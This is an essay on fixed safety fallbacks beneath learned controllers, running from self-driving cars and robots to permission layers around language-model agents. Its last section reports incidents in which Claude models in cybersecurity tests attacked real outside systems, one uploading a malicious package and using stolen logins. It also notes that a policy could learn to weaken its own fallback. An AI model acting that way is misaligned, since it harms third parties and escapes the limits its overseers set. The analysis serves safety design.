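Designers can also set the monitor to wait and check again before it acts. This removes alarms caused by momentary glitches, but a car at 45 miles an hour travels 20 metres for every second of delay.

### What Uber switched off

Uber's experimental self-driving cars were programmed to wait one second after detecting an emergency before responding. One of them killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

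| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Recognised an emergency and began to suppress its response |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually |
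| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Switched off as the human operator turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. The software discarded her past movements each time it changed its classification of her, so it kept treating her as a new object. It was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second suppression because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the second began. The operator was looking down towards a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

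When the second was over, a further rule made the car brake if braking at up to 7 metres per second squared could still avoid the crash. Otherwise, the car only slowed down gradually. It therefore braked least in the most dangerous cases, when hard braking could still have made a fatal impact survivable.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the wait increased the impact speed. In the last 1.2 seconds the car covered about 22 metres. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 miles an hour in about 21 metres. If the software had braked at the start of those 1.2 seconds and the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 14 miles an hour instead of 39. Under the software's own braking limit, it would have hit her at about 24.

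The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber turned both off whenever its computer was driving. Emergency braking was not enabled under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to a preliminary report quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2018). Uber officials later said that Volvo's system was designed for a human driver and was not compatible with Uber's at the time, according to Streetsblog USA (2019).

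Both reasons have some merit. Two systems that both command the brakes can interfere with each other, and the calculation above shows how often a rare-event detector can be wrong. But Uber removed the layer without replacing all of its functions, and the NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads. The remaining safeguard was a person with little to do for long periods, and people's attention is known to drift in that situation.

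Even an alarm that is wrong ten times out of eleven would have justified braking, because a pedestrian's death is far more than ten times as bad as a needless stop on a quiet road at 10 p.m.

The most useful remedies were again better rules, and Uber adopted several after the crash. It kept Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own software drove. Its updated software kept an object's history when the classification changed, and braked as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could no longer prevent a collision. A learned model that accounted for people crossing mid-block would also have helped, but it too could have failed, so Volvo's system would still have been worth keeping as a fallback.

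### A fish that turns the wrong way

So far the triggers have been accidental. A fixed response is also predictable, and an opponent can use that.

Certain fish make an irreversible escape turn when they sense a sudden movement in the water. Scientific American's *Natural-Born Killer* explains that two giant nerve cells, one on each side of the brain, control the turn. A disturbance on the left excites the left cell first. That cell contracts the muscles on the right side of the body, turning the fish to the right, and simultaneously inhibits the muscles on the left so that nothing can interfere with the turn. The movement begins within about seven milliseconds.

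The tentacled snake, a small water snake from Southeast Asia, exploits the escape reflex of fish. It waits motionless with its head and neck bent into a J until a fish swims into the bend. Then it twitches part of its body on the side of the fish opposite its head, and the fish turns away from the twitch, towards the snake's mouth. Vanderbilt University's *Water snake with a unique angle* reports that the biologist Kenneth Catania filmed 120 attacks by four snakes with a high-speed camera, and that 78% of the fish turned towards the head.

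The snake aims its strike at the place where the fish's head is about to be, because it has no time to track the fish by eye during the strike. Fish that don't perform the reflex usually escape, because the snake strikes at the wrong spot. *Evolution of Brains and Behavior for Optimal Foraging* (Catania, 2013) describes tests with laboratory-born snakes that had never met a live fish. They also struck at the fish's future position, so the snake's aim is as inborn as the fish's reflex.

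Catania uses what Richard Dawkins called the rare enemy effect to explain why evolution hasn't removed such a dangerous reflex. Most disturbances in the water come from other predators, and the reflex works against them. Suppose that turning away raises a fish's chance of surviving an ordinary attack from 50% to 80%, but lowers its chance against a tentacled snake from 50% to 10%. If snakes make one attack in 100, the reflex improves average survival by about 29 percentage points. It would help overall unless snakes made more than about 43% of attacks.

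A fish would do better if it could tell a snake's twitch from another predator's approach, but the snake's jaws arrive in about 25 milliseconds, which leaves hardly any time to do so. Any delay would also make the fish easier prey for other predators. Selection also acts more strongly on the snake, because it must fool fish to eat, while most fish never meet a tentacled snake.

Engineers can't rely on the enemy staying rare, because a person, unlike the snake, can publish a way to trigger a machine's fallback, and it may then work on every machine with the same software. An attacker can make a vehicle brake by making it detect a hazard that isn't there, perhaps just to stop it or perhaps to make the vehicle behind hit it. Such attacks raise the number of false alarms in the earlier calculation without changing the number of true ones, and testing under ordinary conditions won't reveal the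 increase.

Better sensing helps if the attacker has to deceive several kinds of sensor at once. A learned model may detect some tricks, although attackers can look for weaknesses in it too. Unlike the fish, a car can also cancel a response after starting it. It can start to brake at the first sign of an obstacle and release the brakes a fraction of a second later if a second sensor detects nothing there.

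## How much should a learned policy be able to change its fallback?

Developers and researchers give four answers. NVIDIA puts a fixed, hand-written driving system beneath its learned one. Some researchers keep a fixed set of verified backups but let the situation determine, within limits, which one acts or how strongly. Waymo uses a separate safety layer that is also learned. Wayve and Tesla favour a single neural network that turns sensor data into driving (an end-to-end policy) over a combination of learned and hand-written parts.

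These answers mix up two questions: whether people wrote the layer by hand, and whether it fails for different reasons from the policy.

### What independence is worth

Suppose a policy fails in one difficult situation out of 10,000 and its fallback fails in one out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together in

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

of these situations. Now suppose that a shared fault, such as a camera dazzled by the sun, makes the fallback fail in half of the situations where the policy fails. The joint rate becomes 1/10,000 × 1/2, or one in 20,000, which is fifty times as high.

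Testing the fallback alone would hardly reveal the problem, because the shared failures make up only half a percent of its failures. Engineers have to look specifically at situations where the policy failed, and collecting 100 of those takes about a million situations.

A crude fallback can therefore be better than a refined one. If the crude fallback fails one time in ten, but independently of the policy, the joint failure rate is one in 100,000, which is one-fifth the rate with the refined fallback that shares a fault with the policy.

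Independence also makes safety easier to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million situations, engineers need about three million situations without a failure. They need only about 30,000 to show that a policy fails less than once in 10,000, and about 300 to show that its fallback fails less than once in 100. They can multiply these rates to get one in a million only if the failures are independent, and testing the parts separately can't establish that.

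The drawback is that false alarms add up. According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a car with three kinds of sensor will brake needlessly three times as often if any one of them can trigger braking. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, instead uses a Primary, a Guardian and a Fallback subsystem, and intends the whole system to fail only if at least two of them do.

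### A second driver made of rules

NVIDIA's software for cars contains two complete driving systems. One is built around Alpamayo, a model trained end to end, and the other is a classical stack with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. In his keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said that nobody can know a learned driver is perfectly safe "until you drive it forever". NVIDIA therefore built the classical stack to be fully traceable, so engineers can find out why it did something. An evaluator lets Alpamayo drive when confidence is high and otherwise hands control to the classical stack.

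NVIDIA describes the guardrails in its safety software as "deterministic, rule-based functions", among them automatic emergency braking. This is the clearest current example of a fixed layer beneath a learned driver. Because the backup can drive, it doesn't have to stop in a traffic lane, as a layer that can only brake might. But it is very different from the small, verified program Sha had in mind for Simplex. Huang said the second stack took six or seven years to build.

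The design depends heavily on the evaluator. A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows a choice between a validated end-to-end plan and a fallback plan, with "anomalies and uncertainty" among the inputs to that choice. If the learned model supplies the measure of uncertainty, it will stay in control when it is wrong but confident. Wan and colleagues give an example with the same flaw, in which a gate skips its check whenever the policy reports high confidence. If a separate component measures the uncertainty, or checks the plan itself for collisions, the classical stack can take over even when the model's reported confidence is high. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the checks on Alpamayo as independent.

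The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car to use both stacks. Its system is a driver-assistance feature, so the driver supervises it and is another fallback. The car has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, and NVIDIA says the car's automatic safety features contributed to it. The rating is evidence that those features work, but it doesn't measure how well the evaluator chooses between the stacks.

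### A learned layer can be independent

Waymo also rejects relying on one network. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls an independent onboard validation layer "non-negotiable" for operating safely at scale without a driver. The layer checks every trajectory the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that break a limit or risk a collision.

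This layer is "AI-based", however, and Waymo says its techniques include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The limits are fixed, but learned components help determine whether a trajectory breaks them. This is useful because many traffic rules are hard to apply without understanding the scene. For example, checking whether a car is giving way properly to a cyclist requires predicting what the cyclist will do, whereas a program can easily check whether the car could physically take a bend at a certain speed.

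A fallback layer can be learned without the policy being able to alter it. Once Waymo has trained and installed the layer, the driving model on the road can't retrain it. The more serious concern is that the two may make the same mistakes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes a single foundation model that predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories for the car and produces signals for validating those trajectories. If that model overlooks a pedestrian, its trajectory may pass through the pedestrian and its validation signals may not flag the error. The more the separate layer relies on those signals, the less it protects against such an error.

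Zoox, another robotaxi company, tries to reduce this overlap. Zoox (2026) describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to judge the main system's planned trajectory. The checker can veto the plan (The Next Web, 2026). Part of the checker is also learned. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Machine Learning Engineer*, the collision avoidance system processes raw sensor data with geometric algorithms and deep learning. Because it starts from raw data, it doesn't inherit the main system's mistakes about which objects are present. Mud on a sensor could still affect both systems, and two networks trained on similar data may miss the same rare object.

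A hand-written layer isn't necessarily independent. If an emergency brake gets its list of obstacles from the policy, it won't respond to a pedestrian the policy missed, however simple its rules are. MCAS followed fixed rules, but one bad sensor was enough to make it push the plane's nose down.

Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers. That is strong evidence that the whole system is safe, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Working that out would require a record of the trajectories the layer blocked.

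### The case for a single network

Alex Kendall, who founded the British company Wayve in 2017, has long argued that one large network will drive better than a collection of hand-built parts. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says many people now accept end-to-end AI but want to add hard constraints or safety guarantees. He thinks attempts to combine a rule-based stack with a learned one often "get the worst of both worlds" or add cost and complexity.

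The main argument is that people can't write a rule for every new situation, so the car must generalise from its training. Kendall points out that every drive includes something the car has never met before, such as a road worker unrolling a carpet beside a pedestrian crossing. Wayve's cars have driven in more than 500 cities in a year, and the company showed a car to journalists in Tokyo four months after it first drove there. Kendall also reports cautious behaviour that emerged from training, such as slowing down in fog or creeping forward at a turn until the car can see round it. On this view, caution belongs in the learned driving policy, which can take account of the whole scene.

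Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* summarises a related argument posted by Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software. Training adjusts Tesla's entire network at once, from the sensor inputs to the controls, so the parts adapt to one another. Elluswamy's example is a car that has to choose between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Human drivers weigh this trade-off without thinking, and a network can learn from them. A fixed rule against crossing the centre line would stop the car from using the empty lane, which is the better choice.

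Critics often object that nobody can understand how such a network reaches its decisions. Kendall replies that engineers now have good tools for studying networks, and that it is naive to expect a single line of code to explain each action of a complex intelligent machine. This is also a fair point about NVIDIA's classical stack, since a program that took years to write can behave in ways that are hard to trace.

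Kendall says that Wayve can't just add data and hope the network's errors go away, and that its design must be "functionally safe". In the car industry, this means that faults in the electronics must not create unreasonable risks. Kendall also favours radar and lidar for cars that drive without supervision, because they provide redundancy. So Wayve's argument against a second, rule-based driver leaves room for other protective mechanisms. Extra sensors guard against a blinded camera, but they don't help if the network misinterprets good data.

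Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found they couldn't meet its safety standard at its scale of operation. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models hallucinate, and that in a car, you can't undo the consequences by refreshing the page (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because a high safety bar favours the company with the longest record.

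The disagreement is mainly about how reliable a single network can become. With the figures from the earlier calculation, a policy would have to fail 100 times less often to be as safe without an independent fallback as it is with one. That may happen, since learned drivers are improving quickly, and as they improve, a fallback's false alarms become a stronger argument against having one. But driving in 500 cities mainly shows that a network can cope with variety. Measuring an error that occurs once in a million situations takes a great many miles without a supervising driver.

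### Choosing among verified backups

Spinal reflexes suggest a compromise, since the basic circuit stays the same while its gain depends on the situation. Jäger and colleagues did something similar with the two backups of their delivery robot. Both follow the path in the same way, but one has a target speed of 1 metre per second and the other 1.5. The slower backup can recover from a wider range of positions, and the faster one gets the robot back to its path sooner. A monitor chooses between them without input from the learned policy. It starts a recovery with a backup known to be able to complete it and changes to the faster one when that becomes possible.

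In a simulation that matched their equations exactly, Jäger and colleagues made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds and repeated this 1,000 times for each arrangement.

| Backups available | Average distance from path at takeover | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Slower only | 0.41 m | 2.8 s |
| Faster only | 0.39 m | 2.3 s |
| Both | 0.44 m | 2.5 s |

Using both backups brought modest gains. The main controller kept control a little longer, and recovery was nearly as quick as with the faster backup alone. The robot always stayed within its one-metre safety limit.

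Results were worse on the physical robot. When the monitor predicted half a second ahead, the robot never crossed the limit in 41 interventions by the slower backup alone or 45 by the faster one alone. With both available, it crossed the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. If the choice of backups had made no difference, the chance of all three violations falling in the group with both would have been about 1 in 28. In the recordings, the violations happened when the monitor switched to the faster backup during a recovery.

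Two backups that each work well alone can fail when one hands over to the other, so the handover needs its own tests. The number of possible handovers also grows quickly with the number of backups. Five backups give ten kinds of handover to check, even if the rules allow changes only to faster ones. All three arrangements stayed within the limit when the monitor's lookahead was three-quarters of a second instead of half a second.

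The monitor estimates how sharply the path bends by fitting a circle to nearby points, and this estimate can also be wrong. With few points, noise causes needless interventions, but with many, the monitor can underestimate the curvature at the start of a sharp bend and intervene too late.

In a final urban test, Jäger and colleagues used a neural network that had learned from a person steering the robot, and set the monitor to look 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path, and the backups intervened about once per run, for roughly a second. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a learned policy can keep control most of the time above such a layer.

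### Borrowing the policy's lane lines

A safety layer that understands little of the scene often intervenes unnecessarily. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this in *Synergistic Simplex* by letting the layer use some of the learned system's perception, which safety standards normally forbid.

They started from an earlier design in which a classical lidar program looks for obstacles that the learned system has missed. The program is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program's settings. If *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres, the program would detect anything at least 47 centimetres tall at 27 metres, the stopping distance of the car in the earlier braking example. The guarantee therefore sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time for obstacles of a given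 height.

This program has no information about lanes, so the layer may brake hard for a parked car that isn't in the way. Bansal and colleagues gave the program the lane boundaries that the learned system detects. With these, the layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything beyond that.

They also worked out which learned information the layer may use. It may use lane detection, because lane detection neither feeds into nor depends on obstacle detection, the function the layer checks. It may not use a learned component that prepares the images for obstacle detection, because one fault in that component could stop both the policy and the fallback from detecting obstacles.

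The researchers tested the idea in a driving simulator, with ten runs per case. They made the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle close by in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Finished 10 of 10 routes |
| With the earlier safety layer | Stopped in time in all 10 | Finished 1 of 10 |
| With lane information added | Stopped in time in all 10 | Finished 7 of 10 |

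The lane information removed most of the needless stops without causing a collision. But the researchers assumed that lane detection always worked, so the test did not measure the risk of borrowing its output.

Their equations do include that risk. Let *a* be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads to unsafe driving on its own, *b* the same for an obstacle-detection fault (unrelated to the *b* above), and *c* the probability that a lane fault also spoils the safety layer. If only obstacle detection fails, both versions of the layer keep the car safe. If both functions fail, the probability of unsafe driving is *a* with the earlier layer and *a* + *bc*(1 − *a*) with the new one. For *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, that is 20% with the earlier layer and 56% with the new one, compared with 92% with no layer. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, which is true only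 if *c* is small or the two functions rarely fail together.

Lane and obstacle detection might fail together fairly often, because in the test both were outputs of one network that used the same camera and lidar data. Neither output feeds into the other, which satisfies the paper's definition of independence, but heavy rain or a fault in a shared part of the network could spoil both. The researchers excluded sensor failures from their analysis. Developers should therefore measure how often both functions fail at once before using this design.

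The fallback layer can also send information to the learned planner. If it rejects a plan, it can send the obstacle's location and request a new plan, and it brakes only if the new plan is unsafe too. In a separate simulation, the car finished its route in 29 of 39 runs when the planner had this information. This lets the policy respond to its fallback without being able to change it. But a second try adds risk if the check is fallible, because it gives an unsafe plan another chance to pass.

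### A robot that is already falling

All these designs rely on engineers being able to write at least one decent backup. They may not be able to for a falling humanoid, because a fixed crouch or sideways roll will be wrong in many cases. The best movement depends on how fast the robot is turning, which foot is on the ground, what it is carrying and who is nearby.

A learned recovery controller can take all of this into account. Engineers can push a simulated robot over many thousands of times and reward it for regaining its balance or, if that is impossible, for landing gently and away from people. A network has enough time to act, since a controller that updates 50 times a second can issue 60 commands during the 1.2-second fall calculated earlier.

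In the best comparison so far, Zhang and colleagues pushed a humanoid and found that the learned filter did only about as well as the best simple filter. So even here, developers should try a simple rule before assuming they need a learned one.

If a learned recovery controller turns out to be better, it can still be separate from the walking policy. It can have its own network, which engineers train on falls and then freeze, and its own sensor for tilt and rotation. A simple threshold can start it, and a simple rule can cut the power once the robot is lying still. Then only the movement in between can't be verified, and no verified alternative exists for that part.

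### What the policy may adjust

In the earlier braking example, a policy that can adjust its fallback has an advantage. If it recognises rain, it could set the emergency brake to act at 27 metres on a dry road and at 52 on a wet one, which would prevent both late and needless braking.

But if the policy misclassifies a wet road as dry, it drives too fast and also sets the brake to engage too late. The same error affects both the policy and the fallback, so their failures are no longer independent.

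A short calculation shows when the advantage outweighs this danger. Of all the situations in which the policy fails, let *q* be the share that a fixed fallback also fails to handle, and *r* the share that a well-adjusted fallback fails to handle. Let *d* be the share in which the policy's mistake also disables the fallback. Letting the policy adjust the fallback reduces failures only if

*d* + (1 − *d*)*r* < *q*.

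Suppose a good fixed brake fails in 1% of these situations and a well-adjusted one in 0.1%. Adjustment helps only if the policy disables the brake in less than 0.9% of its failures, which is very hard to achieve. For a falling robot, a fixed crouch might fail in 50% of cases and an adjusted response in 10%. Adjustment then helps as long as the policy disables the response in less than 44% of its failures. A policy should therefore have little ability to change a fallback that already works well, and can have more where the fixed response is poor.

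Limits on the adjustment make *d* less harmful. The designers could let the policy choose any braking distance between 27 and 52 metres. If it wrongly chose 27 on a wet road, the car would still brake and hit the obstacle at 14 metres per second instead of 20. Alternatively, the designers could set the distance at 52 metres and let the policy only increase it. A mistake could then cause needless braking but could never delay the brake, although the car could not use a shorter distance on dry roads.

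Some fallbacks have to be switched off at times, as Auto GCAS is during landing. The evidence for switching one off should come from something other than the policy. For example, a switch on the landing gear can show that an aircraft is about to land even if the policy's estimate of the aircraft's position is wrong.

A policy that can turn down its fallback during training may learn to do so, because interventions are common and each one reduces its reward, while serious accidents are rare. Designers can prevent this by leaving the fallback's settings out of the policy's actions.

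The fallback's settings can also change between drives. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one configuration of a backup, so a learned system could suggest new settings based on the day's driving and a verification program could accept or reject them overnight. The robot would still need physical tests before using them, because the handover that crossed the limit on the pavement had passed every check in simulation.

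## Do language-model agents need fixed layers too?

In a language-model agent, a model such as Claude or GPT works towards a goal by making tool calls, which are structured requests for other software to run code, pay a bill or send a message. The model is a learned policy and the tool call is its action, so engineers can put a fallback layer between the model and its tools, much as they put one between a driving network and the brakes. The main reason is again that a small fixed part is easier to trust than a large learned one.

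### Permissions, limits and approvals

Companies applied most of these layers to employees long before they had agents. Permission rules determine which tools an agent may use and with what inputs, so it might be allowed to read a calendar but not delete entries. A spending limit caps the money it can commit, and a rate limit caps how many calls it can make in a given period. Network isolation blocks connections to all but a few listed addresses. A layer can also require a person's approval for irreversible actions.

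*AgentSpec* (2025), a language for writing such rules, builds each one from a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a financial transaction might trigger a rule that checks whether the amount exceeds a threshold and, if so, asks the user to confirm. The trigger and condition make up the monitor, and the response takes the place of the backup controller. In software, the response is often just a refusal with a reason attached, which an agent, unlike a motor, can read before trying something else.

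### Deleting a database

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an agent to cut costs by removing unused databases. The agent finds one called "orders_old" that no program has read for nine days and proposes to delete it.

The layer first checks permissions. The agent's account can request a deletion, but only the layer has the password needed to carry it out. This meets Wan and colleagues' requirement that the agent be unable to bypass the layer.

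Next, the layer queries the database system directly and ignores the agent's description, which may have called the database an old test copy. Suppose the query shows that the database holds real customer orders and that the last backup is 26 hours old. A fixed rule forbids the immediate deletion of real customer data.

The layer could block the deletion, but a better design substitutes the closest reversible action, as a safety filter would, by taking the database offline and keeping it for 30 days. If the monthly invoicing program needs the database, the program will fail on the first of the month and an engineer can restore the database within minutes.

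After 30 days, permanent deletion needs a person's approval. The approval request shows the facts the layer collected as well as the agent's summary, and approval covers only this database. A rate limit of two removals a day applies throughout. If the agent's idea of "unused" is wrong and it has selected 40 databases, the shop will probably notice after the first two are removed.

### How this differs from driving a car

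There is little need for a software preflex in that example, because the database could wait a month, whereas a falling robot has about a second to respond. Speed becomes important when many agents act at once. Suppose 200 agents share a daily budget of $10,000. If they all check the budget at the same moment, find it unspent and each place a $100 order, they spend $20,000. To prevent this, the layer must subtract each order from the budget before it considers the next one. A program can do that in a fraction of a millisecond, much faster than a person reading the orders.

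Human approval also gets harder as the number of agents grows. If a fault makes all 200 agents ask for approval at once, the requests pile up, as those from Waymo's cars did during the power cut.

Dangerous states are harder to define in software. The car's safety condition was one line of algebra about distance and speed. "Don't send confidential information to outsiders" has no such formula, because someone has to decide what is confidential and who counts as an outsider. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) limits its method to rules that a program can decide from the proposed call and the current contents of the database. This usually includes rules about amounts, recipients and frequency, but not rules that need legal interpretation.

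Software has one large advantage here because people can often undo its actions, unlike a car's collision with a pedestrian. For example, a company can restore a database if it has a good backup. An engineer who can't define harm can still ask whether an action is reversible, and that question partly serves the same purpose as a car's viability check. It doesn't help with messages, because nobody can undo the recipient's having read one.

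An agent also has a simpler safe state than a humanoid in mid-stride, because it can usually just stop. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. Database designers solve this problem with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Other cases have no such remedy. While an agent waits for approval to disconnect a computer that an intruder has taken over, the intruder can keep using it.

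The most serious difference is that the same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the context. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) met this problem in *NOMOS* when testing a fixed layer against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads while it works. In a simulated bank, one of their rules allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or paid before. The layer reduced the attacks' success rate from 46.5% to zero.

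But one of the ordinary tasks was to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The rule could not distinguish an honest bill's account number from one planted by an attacker, so the layer blocked both. Wan and colleagues' result about two roads that look alike applies here too. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of its tasks with the layer and 79.2% without it. With only 16 tasks, that difference could be due to chance. In the worst-affected of four simulated workplaces, the layer reduced task completion by up to 76 percentage points. Almost all of the lost tasks required the agent to act on something it had found by reading.

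### An airline's rulebook

Two 2026 studies measured fixed layers on the same test, a simulated airline in which an agent deals with customers and changes their bookings. The agent has a written policy, but the booking software doesn't enforce it. If the agent cancels a ticket against the policy, the software carries out the cancellation and reports no error.

Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks by hand. Before a change, each check reads the booking database and either allows the change or rejects it with a reason. With the checks, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%. Success rose because many failures had been policy violations, and blocking a violation gave the agent a chance to find a permitted solution.

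The checks read the database rather than the conversation because customers can give false information. In one task, a customer does this to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents without the check handled the request correctly in at most one of 16 runs, while agents with it did so in all 16.

The checks varied widely in quality. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage check blocked 42 calls, 40 of which were legitimate. A fixed rule can still be wrong, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) also notes about its own rules. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

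GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also improved with the checks, from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues treat this as suggestive because they ran each task only five times and didn't repeat the experiment.

Yu and colleagues tried to avoid writing rules by hand. A language model reads the policy once and drafts the rules, an ordinary program checks the drafts for defects, and the surviving rules run without a model. The checks turned out to be essential. The model turned an instruction to identify the customer before doing anything into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the tools for identifying customers. Without the checks, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five rules for a simulated shop could never have worked.

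They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 shop tasks four times each, with a fairly small open model as the agent.

| | Airline, no layer | Airline, with layer | Shop, no layer | Shop, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes made to the database | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
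| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Neither change in the share of tasks completed is statistically clear. The fall in violations is large, but its size depends on how one reads the policy. Most of the violations were changes that the customer hadn't confirmed, and Yu and colleagues required a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rates without the layer drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. Even then, the layer prevents most violations. The count covers only the parts of the policy that the researchers turned into a checklist.

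The layer also made a few real mistakes. The policy lets holders of the cheapest tickets pay for a better cabin but not change their flights. One rule treated their requests for a better cabin as flight changes and refused them.

Results from computer security support the same conclusion. In *SOCpilot* (2026), models from two companies planned responses to cyberattacks under the same written policy and broke it at different rates. After a fixed program checked the plans, both rates fell close to zero, and the plans still covered the necessary tasks. But every violation involved a missing approval, which is the easiest kind for a program to catch, and the test cases never triggered the other kinds of rule.

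### Rules that a model has learned

Developers also try to teach models rules. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains absolute prohibitions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has firm rules too, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the constitution puts more emphasis on character. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them.

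However absolute its wording, a rule in a training document only makes an action less likely, perhaps very much less likely, because the model has to learn to follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec. A permission rule blocks the request whenever the rule applies, whatever the model has learned. An enforced rule can still fail if it has a bug or covers the wrong actions, while a trained model may not have learned to apply its rule in an unfamiliar situation.

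OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 to rely more on judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they will meet situations their instructions don't address, and will need to understand what people intend and value to handle them well. They should do this while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

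This is a good argument about situations that the rules don't cover, and the database example supports it. No rule in that layer could detect that a database nobody had read for nine days might still matter to the monthly invoices. An agent with good judgement would have thought of it and asked the finance department. The layer only made the mistake easy to reverse. But the argument gives no reason to remove an enforced rule from situations that the rule does cover.

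A third method is to put the rules in the model's instructions, which helps a great deal but isn't sufficient. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested agents in situations designed to provoke violations. Agents that hadn't seen the policy broke it more than 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, when given the policy, still broke it in 14.8% of cases in one set of tests and 13.2% in another. Adding a separate model trained to judge proposed actions reduced these rates to 8.2% and 7.9%. That model sits outside the agent, but it is learned, not fixed.

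### When only judgement was left

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents during cybersecurity tests that show what can happen when the enforced boundary is missing. In these tests, a Claude model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. The models were also running without the filters that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests. The only remaining safeguard was the models' own judgement, and in all four incidents they broke into real outside systems.

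Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognized that the systems were real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded that the systems were real at only about 1% of its steps.

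The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to uploading the package, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. It stopped using its original route only when a line stated outright that the computer was live on the public internet.

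Anthropic also inserted a reminder that the model was allowed to target only the systems named in the task, and varied how many turns the model took between the reminder and the harmful action.

| Turns since the reminder | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The incident lasted for nearly 1,900 actions. If an instruction's effect can fall by more than half in three turns, an instruction given at the start of such a long task may have little effect by the end, whereas a network block stays equally effective throughout.

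Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and could be reached from the test network. The broken boundary therefore failed to stop the attack and also gave the model a reason to think the attack was permitted.

Under the new Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation. This rule is sensible because the model doesn't have to work out whether the world is real. But it is still a trained rule, and Mythos 5 often carried on after writing that its target might be real.

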